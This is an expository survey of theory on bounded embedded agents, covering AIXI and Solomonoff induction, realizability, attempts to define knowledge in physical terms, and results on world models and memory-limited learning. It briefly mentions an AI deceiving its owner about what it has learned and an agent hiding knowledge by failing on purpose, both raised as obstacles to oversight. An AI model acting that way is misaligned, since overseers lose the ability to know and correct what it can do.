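# How Bounded Embedded Agents Learn, and the Problems of Self-Reference

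## What is a bounded embedded agent?

An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions to pursue a goal. An *embedded agent* is a physical part of the environment it models and acts on. A *bounded agent* has finite memory and computing time, so it cannot work out every consequence of its beliefs. People, animals, robots and programs running on real computers are all both embedded and bounded. The best-developed mathematical theories of ideal learning give strong guarantees, but they describe agents that are neither embedded nor bounded. Much of the research on bounded embedded agents is about which of those guarantees still hold when the agent has to fit inside the world it is learning about.

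### Outside the game, inside the world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares the agent in standard theory to a person playing a video game. The player sees a screen and presses buttons, and has no other contact with the game. To the player, the game is a function that takes a sequence of button presses and returns a sequence of pictures. A player who can hold the whole game in mind can work out what each possible sequence of presses would produce and pick the one that scores best. A player who does not know which game is on can keep every possible game in mind and rule out those that the pictures contradict. Players never have to think about themselves, because no button press can alter the brain that chose it.

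A robot that runs the warehouse containing its own computer is an embedded agent. Demski and Garrabrant list four ways such an agent differs from the player.

An embedded agent has no fixed input and output channels. A robot's arm, for example, can knock over the cabinet that holds the robot's processor, and heat from its motors can slow its calculations. If a second robot runs the same software, it makes the same decision in a place the first robot's arm cannot reach.

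A bounded embedded agent is smaller than its environment, so it cannot store an exact model of even one world it might be in, let alone all of them.

The robot can reason about itself and change itself. Before it rewrites its own software, it has to judge whether the new version will still pursue the same goals, even though the new version may know more than the current one.

It is also made of the same kind of parts as everything else in the warehouse. Other things can damage these parts, and the parts can work against one another.

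These differences are connected. The robot can change itself because it has parts. A world much larger than the robot has room for copies of it, and copies are one reason the channels blur. Demski and Garrabrant still use the list to sort the research into four areas: decision theory (what choosing means when the choice is itself a fact about the world), embedded world-models (how to represent a large world from within), robust delegation (how an agent can rely on a more capable successor) and subsystem alignment (how to stop an agent's parts from pursuing their own aims).

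Researchers call the video-game picture *dualistic* because it separates the agent from the world. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) points out that the picture is accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, which explains why it is so common in AI research. It is inaccurate when the environment also computes the agent.

### Learning by weighing hypotheses

The player who crosses off impossible games is doing a simple form of Bayesian updating. A Bayesian learner starts with a *hypothesis class*, a set of possible worlds, each of which gives a probability to every sequence of observations. Each hypothesis has a prior weight. When an observation arrives, the learner multiplies each weight by the probability which that hypothesis gave to the observation, then rescales the weights so that they again add up to one. The learner's own forecast is the weighted average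 of all the forecasts, the *Bayesian mixture*:

$$\xi(x_{1:n}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu \, \nu(x_{1:n})$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the hypothesis class, $w_\nu$ is the prior weight of hypothesis $\nu$, and $\nu(x_{1:n})$ is the probability $\nu$ assigns to the first $n$ observations.

No term in the sum is negative, so the mixture is at least as large as any one of its terms. If $\mu$ is the true hypothesis, then $\xi(x_{1:n}) \geq w_\mu \, \mu(x_{1:n})$ for any observations. Hutter (2006) calls this the mixture's most important property in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, and a short calculation shows why.

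Under *log loss*, a forecaster who gave probability $p$ to what then happened loses $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. The loss is zero if $p$ is 1, one bit if $p$ is 1/2, and ten bits if $p$ is 1/1,024. Over a whole sequence, the losses add up to $\log_2(1/P)$, where $P$ is the probability the forecaster gave to the sequence. If the true hypothesis has prior weight $2^{-10}$, or 1/1,024, the mixture gives every sequence at least 1/1,024 of the probability that the true hypothesis gives it. The learner's total loss is therefore at most ten bits more than that of a forecaster who knew the true hypothesis from the start, however many observations there are.

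A learner with 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses reaches the limit exactly if each hypothesis specifies an endless string of zeros and ones and no two strings begin with the same ten digits. Half of the hypotheses predict that the first digit is a zero and half predict a one, so the learner loses one bit on that digit and eliminates half of them. On each of the next nine digits, it loses another bit and eliminates half of those that remain. After ten digits, the learner has lost ten bits and has only one hypothesis left, so it never loses another bit.

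When the true hypothesis gives only probabilities for what comes next, the learner can forecast well without identifying it. By Hutter's bound for this case, the sum over all time of the expected squared differences between the learner's probabilities and the true ones is at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$, or about 6.9 in the example. Because this total is finite and the sequence is endless, the differences must shrink towards zero.

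### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Bayes' rule doesn't specify which class of hypotheses to use or how to weight them. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed using a single class for every problem. *Solomonoff induction* is Bayesian prediction over all hypotheses that a computer program can express, with weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu$. Simpler hypotheses start with more weight, and none starts with zero. In the example above, this means that if a ten-bit program describes the world, the learner's extra loss is at most ten bits. Changing the programming language changes $K$ by at most a constant. For observations from any computable source, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a finite bound on the total squared error, proportional to the source's complexity apart from a constant.

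Solomonoff's learner only observes, but *AIXI*, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, also acts. In each cycle, AIXI takes an action, and its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. Its hypotheses are programs that take in actions and return observations and rewards, and it weights them as Solomonoff's learner does. For each possible action, AIXI calculates the expected total reward by averaging over the responses that the weighted mixture of programs predicts, assuming that it will choose the best action after each response. It repeats this calculation for later cycles, usually giving less weight to distant rewards, and then takes the action with the highest expected total.

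AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that an action likely to settle a useful question already has a high expected reward, because knowing the answer improves every later choice. By definition, no agent earns more reward on average across these environments, given the same weights. But Leike showed that an unlucky choice of weights can make AIXI behave very badly, so it is optimal only relative to the prior it starts from.

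AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that is outside its environment, as a video-game player is outside the game. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist because its actions depend on what it observes, but nothing in the environment can overwrite the procedure that selects them.

### What the guarantees require

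The ten-bit limit holds because the true hypothesis has nonzero prior weight. As that weight shrinks towards zero, the limit grows without bound. *Realizability* is the assumption that the true environment is in the learner's hypothesis class. The assumption seems mild for a class as large as Solomonoff's, and Leike argues that nothing in current physics suggests the universe is incomputable.

Without realizability, a Solomonoff learner still predicts almost as well as any given computable predictor, because the bound on its loss holds for every hypothesis in the class, true or not. But most of the other properties people want from beliefs are no longer guaranteed. Demski and Garrabrant note that the weights on hypotheses may oscillate forever, the stated probabilities may not match frequencies, and estimates of an average or a hidden cause may be badly wrong.

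A learner in a world with other learners satisfies the *grain of truth* condition if it gives positive prior probability to what actually happens, including the others' behaviour. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) restates a classic theorem that, under this condition, the learner's probabilities for the entire future converge, with probability one, to the true ones. The theorem allows the world to change, so it covers worlds whose other inhabitants keep learning.

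The condition is hard to meet, though. Suppose two players each plan the best response to what they expect the other to do, and player A's actual strategy is missing from player B's class. Adding it changes B's expectations and therefore B's best strategy, which may now be missing from A's class. Adding B's new strategy to A's class then changes A's strategy.

Good forecasts do not ensure good actions either. Theorists measure actions by *regret*, the reward a learner loses compared with the best policy for its environment. A learner does well in the long run if its regret grows more slowly than time, so that its average loss per step approaches zero. *Traps*, situations that a learner cannot escape after a wrong action, can prevent this. Leike contrasts a video game, which the player can always restart, with a robot that drives off a cliff and cannot learn from the mistake.

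### Why AIXI has no place in its own worlds

Incomputability comes in degrees, which determine which worlds AIXI can consider. A quantity is *computable* if a program can calculate it to any desired accuracy. It is *limit-computable* if a program can produce a series of answers that converges to it, though we may never know how close the current answer is. For example, whether a given program will ever stop is limit-computable. A second program can run the first, answer "no" while it is still going, and change the answer to "yes" if it stops. The answer is eventually right, but we can't tell from a long run of "no" whether it will last. *Lower semicomputable* quantities lie between these two levels. A program can approach them from below, with estimates that never decrease.

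AIXI's hypothesis class consists of the lower semicomputable environments. As Meulemans and colleagues note, the mixture over them is also lower semicomputable, so it belongs to the class too. But choosing an action can lead outside the class, because AIXI has to compare the values of two actions. When it has only estimates that are still changing, it may never be able to tell at any finite stage which value is higher. If the two values are exactly equal, the estimates can keep switching order forever.

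*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI, with an endless future and Hutter's original definition of value, is not even limit-computable. With an amended definition of value, a version that accepts any action within a small margin of the best is limit-computable. This version can therefore be approximated in principle, which Leike and Hutter regard as the minimum requirement for an ideal. It is still not lower semicomputable, so it remains outside the class of environments that AIXI considers.

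AIXI is therefore harder to compute than any environment it considers, so no environment in its class contains it. Its prior gives zero weight to any world with an AIXI in it. When two AIXIs meet, neither has a grain of truth about the other, so the convergence theorem does not apply to them. AIXI also cannot represent itself as part of the world. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) avoids this problem by constructing a larger class that contains its own ideal agents.

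Restricting the class to modest programs does not remove the mismatch. Suppose a designer allows only a thousand hypotheses, each a program that finishes within one second. An agent that runs them in turn needs about a thousand seconds before it begins to plan, so it is too slow to be one of its own hypotheses. This is why Demski and Garrabrant object that the theory of AIXI defines rational behaviour only for an agent much bigger than the world it has to learn about. They do not object that AIXI is impossible to run, since an ideal may be useful without being practical.

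### Being small and being inside

Two difficulties are at work here, and either can occur without the other.

A chess program with one minute on its clock is bounded but not embedded, since it is outside the game it reasons about. It has the complete rules, which together with the position determine which moves win, but it doesn't have time to work them out. Ordinary Bayesian theory can't represent this kind of ignorance because it assumes the learner knows every consequence of each hypothesis. A bounded agent might know the exact laws of physics and initial state of the universe and still be unsure what happens tomorrow. Uncertainty about facts that already follow from what one knows is called *logical uncertainty*.

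Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the other difficulty with a map-maker who must draw the final route of a road still under construction. The builders will see the map and deliberately build a different route. Unlimited memory and time would not help the map-maker, because the builders will avoid any definite route the map shows. The problem arises because the map is part of the territory it describes. It has the same form as the liar paradox ("This sentence is not true"), and a diagonal argument turns it into a general limit on what a reasoner can predict about itself.

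In a real agent, each difficulty makes the other worse. A complete model of the warehouse would have to include the robot and the memory that holds the model. An infinite object such as a fractal can contain a full copy of itself, but a finite memory that held a part-by-part copy of itself would have no room left to represent the shelves. Progress on one difficulty can still leave the other unchanged. The enlarged hypothesis class of 2016 lets ideal agents reason about one another without contradiction, but those agents still need unlimited computing time.

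## When has a physical system gained knowledge?

The designer of a Bayesian learner knows which number in its memory is the weight of which hypothesis. We may not know this kind of thing about an embedded agent, for example if it evolved or an automated search produced it, so we have to work out what it has learned from its physical parts. In *The accumulation of knowledge*, Alex Flint (2021) asks what it means, at the level of physics, for knowledge to build up in one region of a closed system, such as a shipping container with animals, plants and computers inside. What measurement would test a claim that knowledge is accumulating in one corner of the container, and what would show what that knowledge is about?

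Flint is concerned that machine learning can produce systems whose workings nobody understands. The owner of a robot vacuum might want to switch it off after finding that it had worked out human psychology, but can't rely on questioning the robot to find this out, since it may be deceiving them. In the opening essay of the series, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), Flint looks for a definition of knowledge that covers everything able to steer the future towards a goal, and that does not assume which parts of the system are agents or computers. Flint tries four definitions and rejects them all.

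### Resemblance and mutual information

A region can gain knowledge without coming to look more like the world around it, so growing resemblance, the simplest test for knowledge, misses some cases. A chart that a ship's crew is drawing on paper passes the test, because the marks have the same layout as the coast. If the crew keeps the chart as a computer file, it can hold the same knowledge, even though the pattern of charges in the memory chips looks nothing like a coastline.

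*Mutual information* doesn't depend on the format. It measures how much the state of one thing reveals about the state of another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Eight equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 3 bits, because it takes three yes-or-no questions to single one out.

Suppose a box is equally likely to be in any of eight bays, four on the left of a warehouse and four on the right. A computer detects which side the box is on and stores the result as a single bit. The box's position has an entropy of 3 bits, and the memory has an entropy of 1 bit. Only eight combinations of position and memory are possible, so their joint entropy is 3 bits. The mutual information is therefore 3 + 1 − 3 = 1 bit, and anyone who reads the memory can find the box with two yes-or-no questions instead of three. An observer could measure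 this without knowing the computer's code by setting up the warehouse many times and recording the box's position and the memory's physical state each time. A single snapshot would not be enough, because mutual information depends on the probabilities of many configurations.

Flint's counterexample is a rock orbiting the Earth. Light bounces off the Earth, strikes the rock and disturbs its electrons. Over time, the rock acquires an enormous amount of mutual information with human affairs, but it doesn't seem to be learning about them. The same problem arises in the warehouse, where light from the box falls on the computer's casing as well as its camera, so the casing also gains mutual information with the box.

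How much information a region holds depends on where we draw its boundary. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the warehouse computer flips its stored bit. There are now sixteen equally likely combinations of box and memory, with a joint entropy of 4 bits, so the mutual information is 3 + 1 − 4 = 0. If we redraw the region to include the coin, its entropy is 2 bits and the mutual information is again 3 + 2 − 4 = 1. Similarly, a photon's trace in a rock is mixed with the traces of many other events. The whole rock may reveal a great deal about the Earth even if no small part does.

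Self-knowledge is another difficulty for measuring knowledge by mutual information, and an important one for embedded agents. The mutual information between an object and itself is the object's entropy. A computer that maps its own processor with a microscope is clearly learning something, but its entropy need not change.

Flint concludes that mutual information is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient. The information also has to be accessible and useful, and the next two definitions are attempts to add these requirements.

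### Recordings and models

A *digital abstraction layer* groups a system's detailed physical states so that the current group is enough to predict the next one. In a computer, vast numbers of electron arrangements count as a 1, and vast numbers of others count as a 0. Anyone who knows all the current ones and zeros can predict the next ones without knowing where each electron is. Flint's third definition counts as knowledge only the mutual information between the groups in such a layer and the detailed state of the world. It includes information that a computer has stored or that evolution has encoded in DNA, and is meant to exclude the scattered marks on the rock.

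In this definition, "the world" must mean everything outside the region. If it included the region itself, the detailed state of the world would fix the memory's contents, and the mutual information would equal the entropy of the memory. A memory full of random digits would then get the highest possible score.

Even then, a video camera that records everything it sees scores higher than a person who forgets the images but understands what happened, because the definition measures only how much information a system has stored. Suppose a robot turns a month of footage into a compact model of its owner's habits and then deletes the footage. Its mutual information with the world falls, even though it can now predict what its owner will do. If it keeps the footage, building the model still doesn't raise its mutual information, because it has made no new observations.

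Logical uncertainty raises the same problem, since a chess program that finds a winning move after an hour's search has learned something without any new observations. Bounded agents gain much of their knowledge by computing from information they already have, and a measure of correlation alone doesn't account for that computation.

### Knowledge that shapes action

Flint's fourth definition, in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), is that knowledge accumulates as a system's actions become more finely tuned to one particular state of its environment. In the paper's example, a computer is searching the sky for a satellite and has enough power to send it one message. Before the search, the computer has a fair chance of reaching the satellite wherever it is. As the computer's estimate of the satellite's position narrows, its chances become excellent if the satellite is there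 and poor if it is anywhere else.

Flint suggests testing what a system has learned by suddenly changing its surroundings. Suppose a computer-driven go-kart uses a camera to plan its way round a right-hand bend. Just as it enters the bend, we freeze the world and replace the bend with a left-hand one. The kart has already started to follow its plan, so it takes the new bend worse than if it had been approaching a left-hand bend all along. The swap makes no difference to a simpler kart that drives straight until it bumps into a wall and then corrects its course. The average drop in performance over many such swaps measures how much the system had learned about its original surroundings.

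The test excludes the video camera. If we fit the simple kart with a recorder that stores all its sensor data, the swap still makes no difference, so the recordings don't count as knowledge. One weakness of the test is that it can count damage as knowledge. A kart whose wheel was bent on the first track would also do worse on the second track than a kart that had been there from the start.

Flint's own objection to this definition is the example of a ship that sinks after its crew has drawn an accurate chart of a coast, but before anyone can use it. Nobody's actions ever depended on the chart, so by this definition the crew learned nothing about the coast. But anyone who boarded the ship before it sank could have seen the knowledge accumulating. Knowledge therefore doesn't have to affect what happens, though it may have to be able to.

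### Do the replies rescue a definition?

Readers of the essays proposed several repairs, but Rohin Shah, who summarised the series for the *Alignment Newsletter*, did not propose any. In a comment on Flint's opening essay, Shah explains that we can use probability theory to work out how to build an agent that has knowledge, but people have knowledge without being ideal Bayesian reasoners, so we also need a theory for recognising knowledge in existing systems. Shah then restates each definition with its counterexample and does not answer any of the four objections.

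The commenter duck_master defended mutual information and accepted that the rock therefore has knowledge. Another commenter, TAG, asked how a system could then ever lack knowledge. The answer was that a system can lack knowledge of a particular fact but cannot lack knowledge altogether. This position is consistent, but accepting it means giving up Flint's aim of distinguishing a rock from a robot that understands people.

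duck_master then suggested that knowledge is "actionable" if its representation is simple enough to act on. This would exclude a computer that stores only scrambled codes of what it sees, which nobody could feasibly reverse. Flint replied that simplicity is not enough. Notches on a piece of wood that record the moon's path are a very simple representation, but they don't give their owner the powers that a textbook of Newtonian mechanics does, even if the textbook is in a complicated file format.

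Chloe Thompson tried measuring a region's knowledge of a fact by how much shorter the shortest program for that fact becomes when it can read the region's contents. Thompson soon withdrew the idea as a solution because the measure is, on average, close to ordinary mutual information, and because it ignores how long the program takes to run. Running time matters at least as much as length for a bounded agent, since a short program might need a million years to get the answer out of a rock.

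The most promising replies involve more than the region itself. Charlie Steiner argued that we count the lost chart as knowledge because we expect people around a chart to be able to read it. To predict this judgment from physics, we would have to model the chart's surroundings and who might read it. John Wentworth proposed treating ignorance as a constraint on action. For example, a medieval smith who cannot tell two kinds of iron apart has to treat them the same way. A note that names the kind of iron removes the constraint, whether or not the smith uses the note.

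This gives the lost chart value because a sailor who had it could have steered differently along different coasts. But it requires us to specify who the possible users are and what they could do. Flint wanted a definition that did not start from agents, and no reply provides one. Chris_Leong doubted that any definition of knowledge independent of goals would work well. Flint agreed that knowledge exists relative to a goal, but still thought there must be an objective difference between an ordinary rock and an alien artefact inscribed so that any intelligent species could decode it.

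### Information that keeps a system going

If knowledge is relative to a goal, one option is to find a goal in the physics, such as survival. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) define *semantic information* as the information a system has about its environment that it needs to keep existing.

They start by dividing the world into a system and an environment, and choosing a period of time and a probability distribution over the starting states. They define the system's *viability*, a measure of how well it persists, as the negative of its entropy, since a living thing stays within a small set of orderly states and disperses when it dies. They then scramble the correlations between the system and its environment and let time run. The value of the information is the difference between the system's resulting viability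 and what it would have been without the scrambling.

A bird that hides food in a forest remembers where the food is. If we moved the bird to a random forest, it couldn't find its food and would be more likely to die within the year, so the information was valuable. Swapping rocks between fields makes almost no difference to how fast they crumble, so rocks have little valuable information about their surroundings. A hurricane is a harder case because, like an animal, it needs a constant flow of energy from its surroundings. But if we moved it to another stretch of warm ocean, it would be much the same an hour later, so it too has little valuable information.

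Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure semantic information by finding the most thorough scrambling that leaves viability unchanged. The correlation that remains is semantic information. Suppose a bird remembers which of eight trees holds its food, which is 3 bits, and which of four songs its neighbour sang yesterday, which is 2 bits. If the bird needs to know the exact tree to survive and the song makes no difference, then 3 of its 5 bits are semantic. The remaining correlation also shows what the information is about, because it gives the probability that the food is in each tree, given the state of the bird's brain.

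On this account, Flint's rock has almost no semantic information, however many photons strike it. The camera's footage doesn't count either if the camera would last just as long without it. The format of the memory doesn't matter. But over any period that includes the shipwreck, scrambling the chart changes nothing, so the crew again counts as having no knowledge of the coast. The account also excludes a robot that understands its owner's psychology but doesn't need to in order to keep running, which is the case Flint wanted to detect.

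Survival is also too narrow a goal. A honeybee that stings a bear usually dies. If we scrambled what it knew about the bear, it would be more likely to live, so by this measure the information has negative value. Kolchinsky and Wolpert take negative values to mean that a system is using its information badly, as a mutant bacterium does if it detects food and swims away. But the bee is using its information well, for the sake of its colony. A researcher can choose a larger system, such as the colony, or another measure of viability, but the answer then depends on that choice. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing the division, the period and the starting distribution that give the most semantic information. This might let researchers locate agents automatically, and of these accounts it comes closest to answering Flint's question about which regions to look at.

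### Reading a machine as a Bayesian reasoner

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, ask when we can consistently treat the states of a physical system as beliefs. Their answer uses an *interpretation map*, which assigns each internal state a probability distribution over the hidden facts of the world. When an input changes the system's state, the map must assign to the new state the old belief updated on that input by Bayes' rule. This requirement applies to every input that the old belief did not rule out.

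Suppose a mechanical counter goes up by one when a coin lands heads and down by one when it lands tails. The coin is one of two kinds, the first landing heads with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3. Each head doubles the odds that the coin is the first kind, and each tail halves them. If we read the number $d$ on the counter as odds of $2^d$ to 1 that the coin is the first kind, the counter follows Bayes' rule exactly. Readings of 0, 1 and 2 then represent probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5.

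The counter also fits other interpretations. If one kind of coin lands heads three-quarters of the time and the other one-quarter, each head triples the odds that the coin is the first kind. The same counter then follows Bayes' rule with odds of $3^d$ to 1, and a reading of 2 represents a probability of 9/10. The counter's physics alone does not determine which beliefs its readings represent, because the interpretation includes a model of how the inputs arise.

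The condition is also very easy to meet. Bayes' rule never changes a belief that is already certain, so we can assign the same certain belief to every state of a rock and treat the rock as a perfectly consistent reasoner. The rock at least gains no knowledge under this interpretation. The video camera is a more serious problem because its state is the complete record of its inputs. We can map each record to whatever an ideal Bayesian would conclude from it, under any model we like. The camera then counts as an ideal reasoner, even though all the inference is in the map.

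The lost chart isn't a problem for this account, because the condition concerns how the crew's notes change as observations come in, not what happens to them later. The account works where the tests of action and survival fail, but it doesn't work where the go-kart test does. A version for bounded agents would also have to limit the computation that goes into the map. Otherwise, a system would count as knowing conclusions that it has no time to draw.

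### What capable agents must have learned

Another approach is to infer a system's knowledge from what it can do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works, and that an observer can recover this knowledge from the agent's choices.

In their theorem, the environment has a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. The probability of moving from one state to another depends only on the current state and the action, and never changes. The agent can reach every state from every other. It sees the state at each step and follows a fixed rule that gives an action for each history and goal. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, such as "go to the kitchen at some point, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such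 sequences. The number $n$ is the goal's *depth*. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

Richens and colleagues count a set of estimates for all the transition probabilities as a *world model*. Let $p$ be the true probability that a particular action leads from one particular state to another, and let $q$ be the observer's estimate of it. The theorem states that the agent's rule for choosing actions determines estimates with errors of at most

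$$|q - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If the true probability is 1/2 and the agent is optimal for goals of depth 101, the error is at most about 0.07. For the same probability, if the agent achieves only half the best success rate but does so for goals of depth 10,001, the error is at most 0.01. The bound is weak for rare events. If the true probability is 0.001, the bound for an optimal agent at depth 101 allows an error of up to 0.0045, more than four times the probability.

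The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a faulty lift goes from the lobby to the roof on 30% of trips and to the cellar on the rest. We give a robot the goal of riding the lift from the lobby ten times and either reaching the roof at most $r$ times or reaching it more than $r$ times. Each option requires a different opening move, so the robot's first action shows which it has chosen. When $r$ is 2, "more than 2" has a 62% chance of success, so an optimal robot chooses it. When $r$ is 3, "at most 3" has a 65% chance, so the robot switches. An observer who has never seen the lift can infer from this switch that the probability of reaching the roof is about 0.3. A less reliable robot may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise.

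Richens and colleagues also prove that long-term goals are essential, since an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next state need not contain a world model. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work, so the probabilities can't be inferred from its choices.

An experiment tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents were trained on records of random behaviour, some longer than others. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of the agents. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The average error shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as in the theorem.

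Richens and colleagues argue that the *good regulator theorem* of 1970 shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best controller of a system responds to each state in a fixed way. A controller that always does the same thing would fit that description, and few people would call it a model of the system, though the theorem is often taken to show that any controller must be one. The theorem that Richens and colleagues prove requires information good enough to simulate the environment.

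*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. An agent that chooses partly at random must still contain a world model if $\delta$ is below 1/2. At 1/2, it could choose between the two sides of every bet by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that, for agents that don't act at random, bets between just two sequences of sub-goals are enough, and that the error then shrinks faster, roughly as $(\log n)/n$.

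The theorem holds even for an agent that cannot see which state it is in. For example, with no time limit, a blind robot that wanders at random will eventually take the lift ten times, so only the opening bet requires knowledge. The robot may win the bet without finding out. Cifuentes points out that the result depends on goals that refer to the true state of the world. If goals refer only to what the agent observes, and everything looks the same to it, the agent can be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities.

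The theorem does not apply to Flint's rock and camera, because neither can pursue goals. The format of the knowledge doesn't matter, because the observer looks only at choices. An agent's rule includes what it would do for goals it is never given, so a crew that could have used its knowledge to reach any harbour has that knowledge even if the ship sinks before it arrives. Without a crew, the chart makes no choices, so by this test it has no model.

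Ability is a sufficient sign of knowledge but not a necessary one. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, an agent may know a great deal about its environment and still fail because it plans badly. An agent can also hide its knowledge by failing on purpose, a worry Flint raised in reply to a suggestion that we judge an AI's knowledge by its bets. Richens and colleagues don't claim that the agent uses its model to plan, and they make no claim about what it knows in any deeper sense.

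In the theorem, the agent is a rule for choosing actions, separate from the environment, so the guaranteed model need not include the agent. The model can also be large. Even the small test environment has up to 2,000 transition probabilities, and the number grows with the square of the number of states. An agent without enough memory to hold an adequate model in any form must therefore fall short on some of the goals.

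## What should a learner do when the world is larger than its memory?

An agent whose memory is too small for an adequate model of its world has to leave something out. It could find the best model that fits and keep it for good, or it could model only its present circumstances and revise the model as they change, which is called *tracking*. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) shows, with a small artificial problem and a program that learns to play Go, that tracking can beat every algorithm that settles on a fixed answer, even when the problem itself never changes.

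### One number in a changing warehouse

Suppose a robot has to predict how long its next trip across a warehouse will take. The answer depends on the positions of several hundred pallets, which forklifts move according to a fixed timetable. A learner with enough memory could learn the timetable and then stop learning. Our robot has room for only one adjustable number, its current prediction $U$. After a trip that takes time $Y$, it makes the update

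$$U_{\text{new}} = U + \alpha\,(Y - U)$$

The step size $\alpha$ determines how far the prediction moves towards the latest result. If the robot uses a step of $1/n$ after the $n$th trip, $U$ is always the average of all trips so far. If it uses a constant step, older trips count for less and less, and the robot is tracking.

Suppose the first 100 trips take 10 minutes each. Then the forklifts block an aisle, and every trip takes 20 minutes. A robot that averages all its trips needs another 100 before its prediction reaches 15 minutes. A robot that tracks with a step of 0.4 predicts 14 minutes after one slow trip and 19.2 after five.

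Adapting fast makes predictions noisier when single trips also vary at random. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) analyses a learner in this situation that stores one number. For example, suppose the expected trip time drifts around a long-run average with a standard deviation of one minute, and keeps 95% of its deviation from one trip to the next. Single trips vary around the expected time with a standard deviation of half a minute. The averaging robot ends up predicting the long-run average, so its mean squared error about the expected time is 1. The tracking robot's error is 0.21 with a step of 0.4, but rises to 0.35 with a step of 1, because it then repeats the last trip time, including the noise.

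Tracking is not always better than averaging. If the expected time never changed, the tracking robot would keep reacting to noise and its error would stay at about 0.06, while the averaging robot's error would shrink to zero. If someone shuffled all the pallets between trips, the last trip would not help predict the next, and tracking would have an error of 1.31, compared with 1 for averaging. A small memory therefore justifies tracking only when the near future resembles the recent past.

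The same world can seem fixed to one learner and changing to another. Kumar and colleagues describe an agent that predicts electricity prices in a world with two seasons, each with its own permanent pattern. A large neural network learns both patterns and stops changing. A network with room for only one pattern does better by relearning each pattern when its season arrives.

### The best program for a given machine

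We can't call the small network irrational for forgetting last winter, since it has no room to remember it. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) gives a standard that accounts for such limits, unlike perfect rationality, which requires the best action at every instant given what the agent has observed. No agent achieves perfect rationality in a non-trivial environment, because choosing takes time. A weaker standard requires only that the agent eventually reach the right answer, but a chess program can meet it and still take $10^{50}$ times too long to move. We could instead require the best combination of calculation and move within the time limit, but finding it is often harder than the chess problem.

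Russell and Subramanian's solution is to judge programs instead of actions. An agent has *bounded optimality* if no other program that its machine could run would do better in its environment:

$$l^{*} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, E)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, and $V$ measures how well program $l$ performs on that machine in environment $E$. The set is finite, so a best program always exists. The designer can search for it in advance, and the agent never has to justify each calculation at run time.

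Limits on the machine can change which behaviour is best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When unbounded players know how many rounds they will play, constant betrayal is the only equilibrium. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Neyman that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if the players' memories are small enough compared with the number of rounds. In the simplest case, a player with fewer memory states than there are rounds can't count down to the last round, so it can't wait until then to betray.

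Bounded optimality gives no general method for finding the best program, which depends on the environment the designer has in mind. For the warehouse robot, it depends on how quickly the pallets move.

### Remembering against adapting

Kumar and colleagues apply the same idea to agents that never stop learning. Each agent tries to maximise its long-run average reward per step, with a limit on computation in each step. Under this objective, forgetting does harm only if the lost information would have been useful later. Even then, an agent that can relearn quickly loses little, like a programmer who has forgotten a language and picks it up again for a year-long project. A weakness of this objective is that no finite period affects a long-run average, so an agent that wastes its first 10,000 steps can score as well as one that doesn't.

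A memory limit can also make regret permanent. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a stream of zeros and ones in which each digit differs from the last with a fixed but unknown probability $p$. Suppose $p$ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7. An agent with ample memory learns which it is, and then predicts 90% of digits correctly if $p$ is 0.1 and 70% if $p$ is 0.7, an average of 80%. An agent with one bit of memory can store the latest digit but not an estimate of $p$. Since $p$ averages 0.4, less than half, this agent always predicts that the digit will stay the same, and it is right 90% or 30% of the time, an average of 60%. However much data it sees, it averages 0.2 fewer correct predictions per step than the agent with ample memory.

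The limit forces a choice at every update, between keeping old information and taking in new. For an ideal predictor in a statistically steady process, with inputs that don't depend on the past, Kumar and colleagues divide the long-run error due to missing information into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \underbrace{I(\text{future};\, U_{t-1} \mid U_t, O_t)}_{\text{forgetting}} + \underbrace{I(\text{future};\, O_t \mid U_t)}_{\text{implasticity}}$$

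$U_t$ is the agent's memory after observation $O_t$, and the bar means "given". *Forgetting* is the information about the future that was in the old memory but is in neither the new memory nor the latest observation. *Implasticity* is the information about the future in the latest observation that the agent failed to store.

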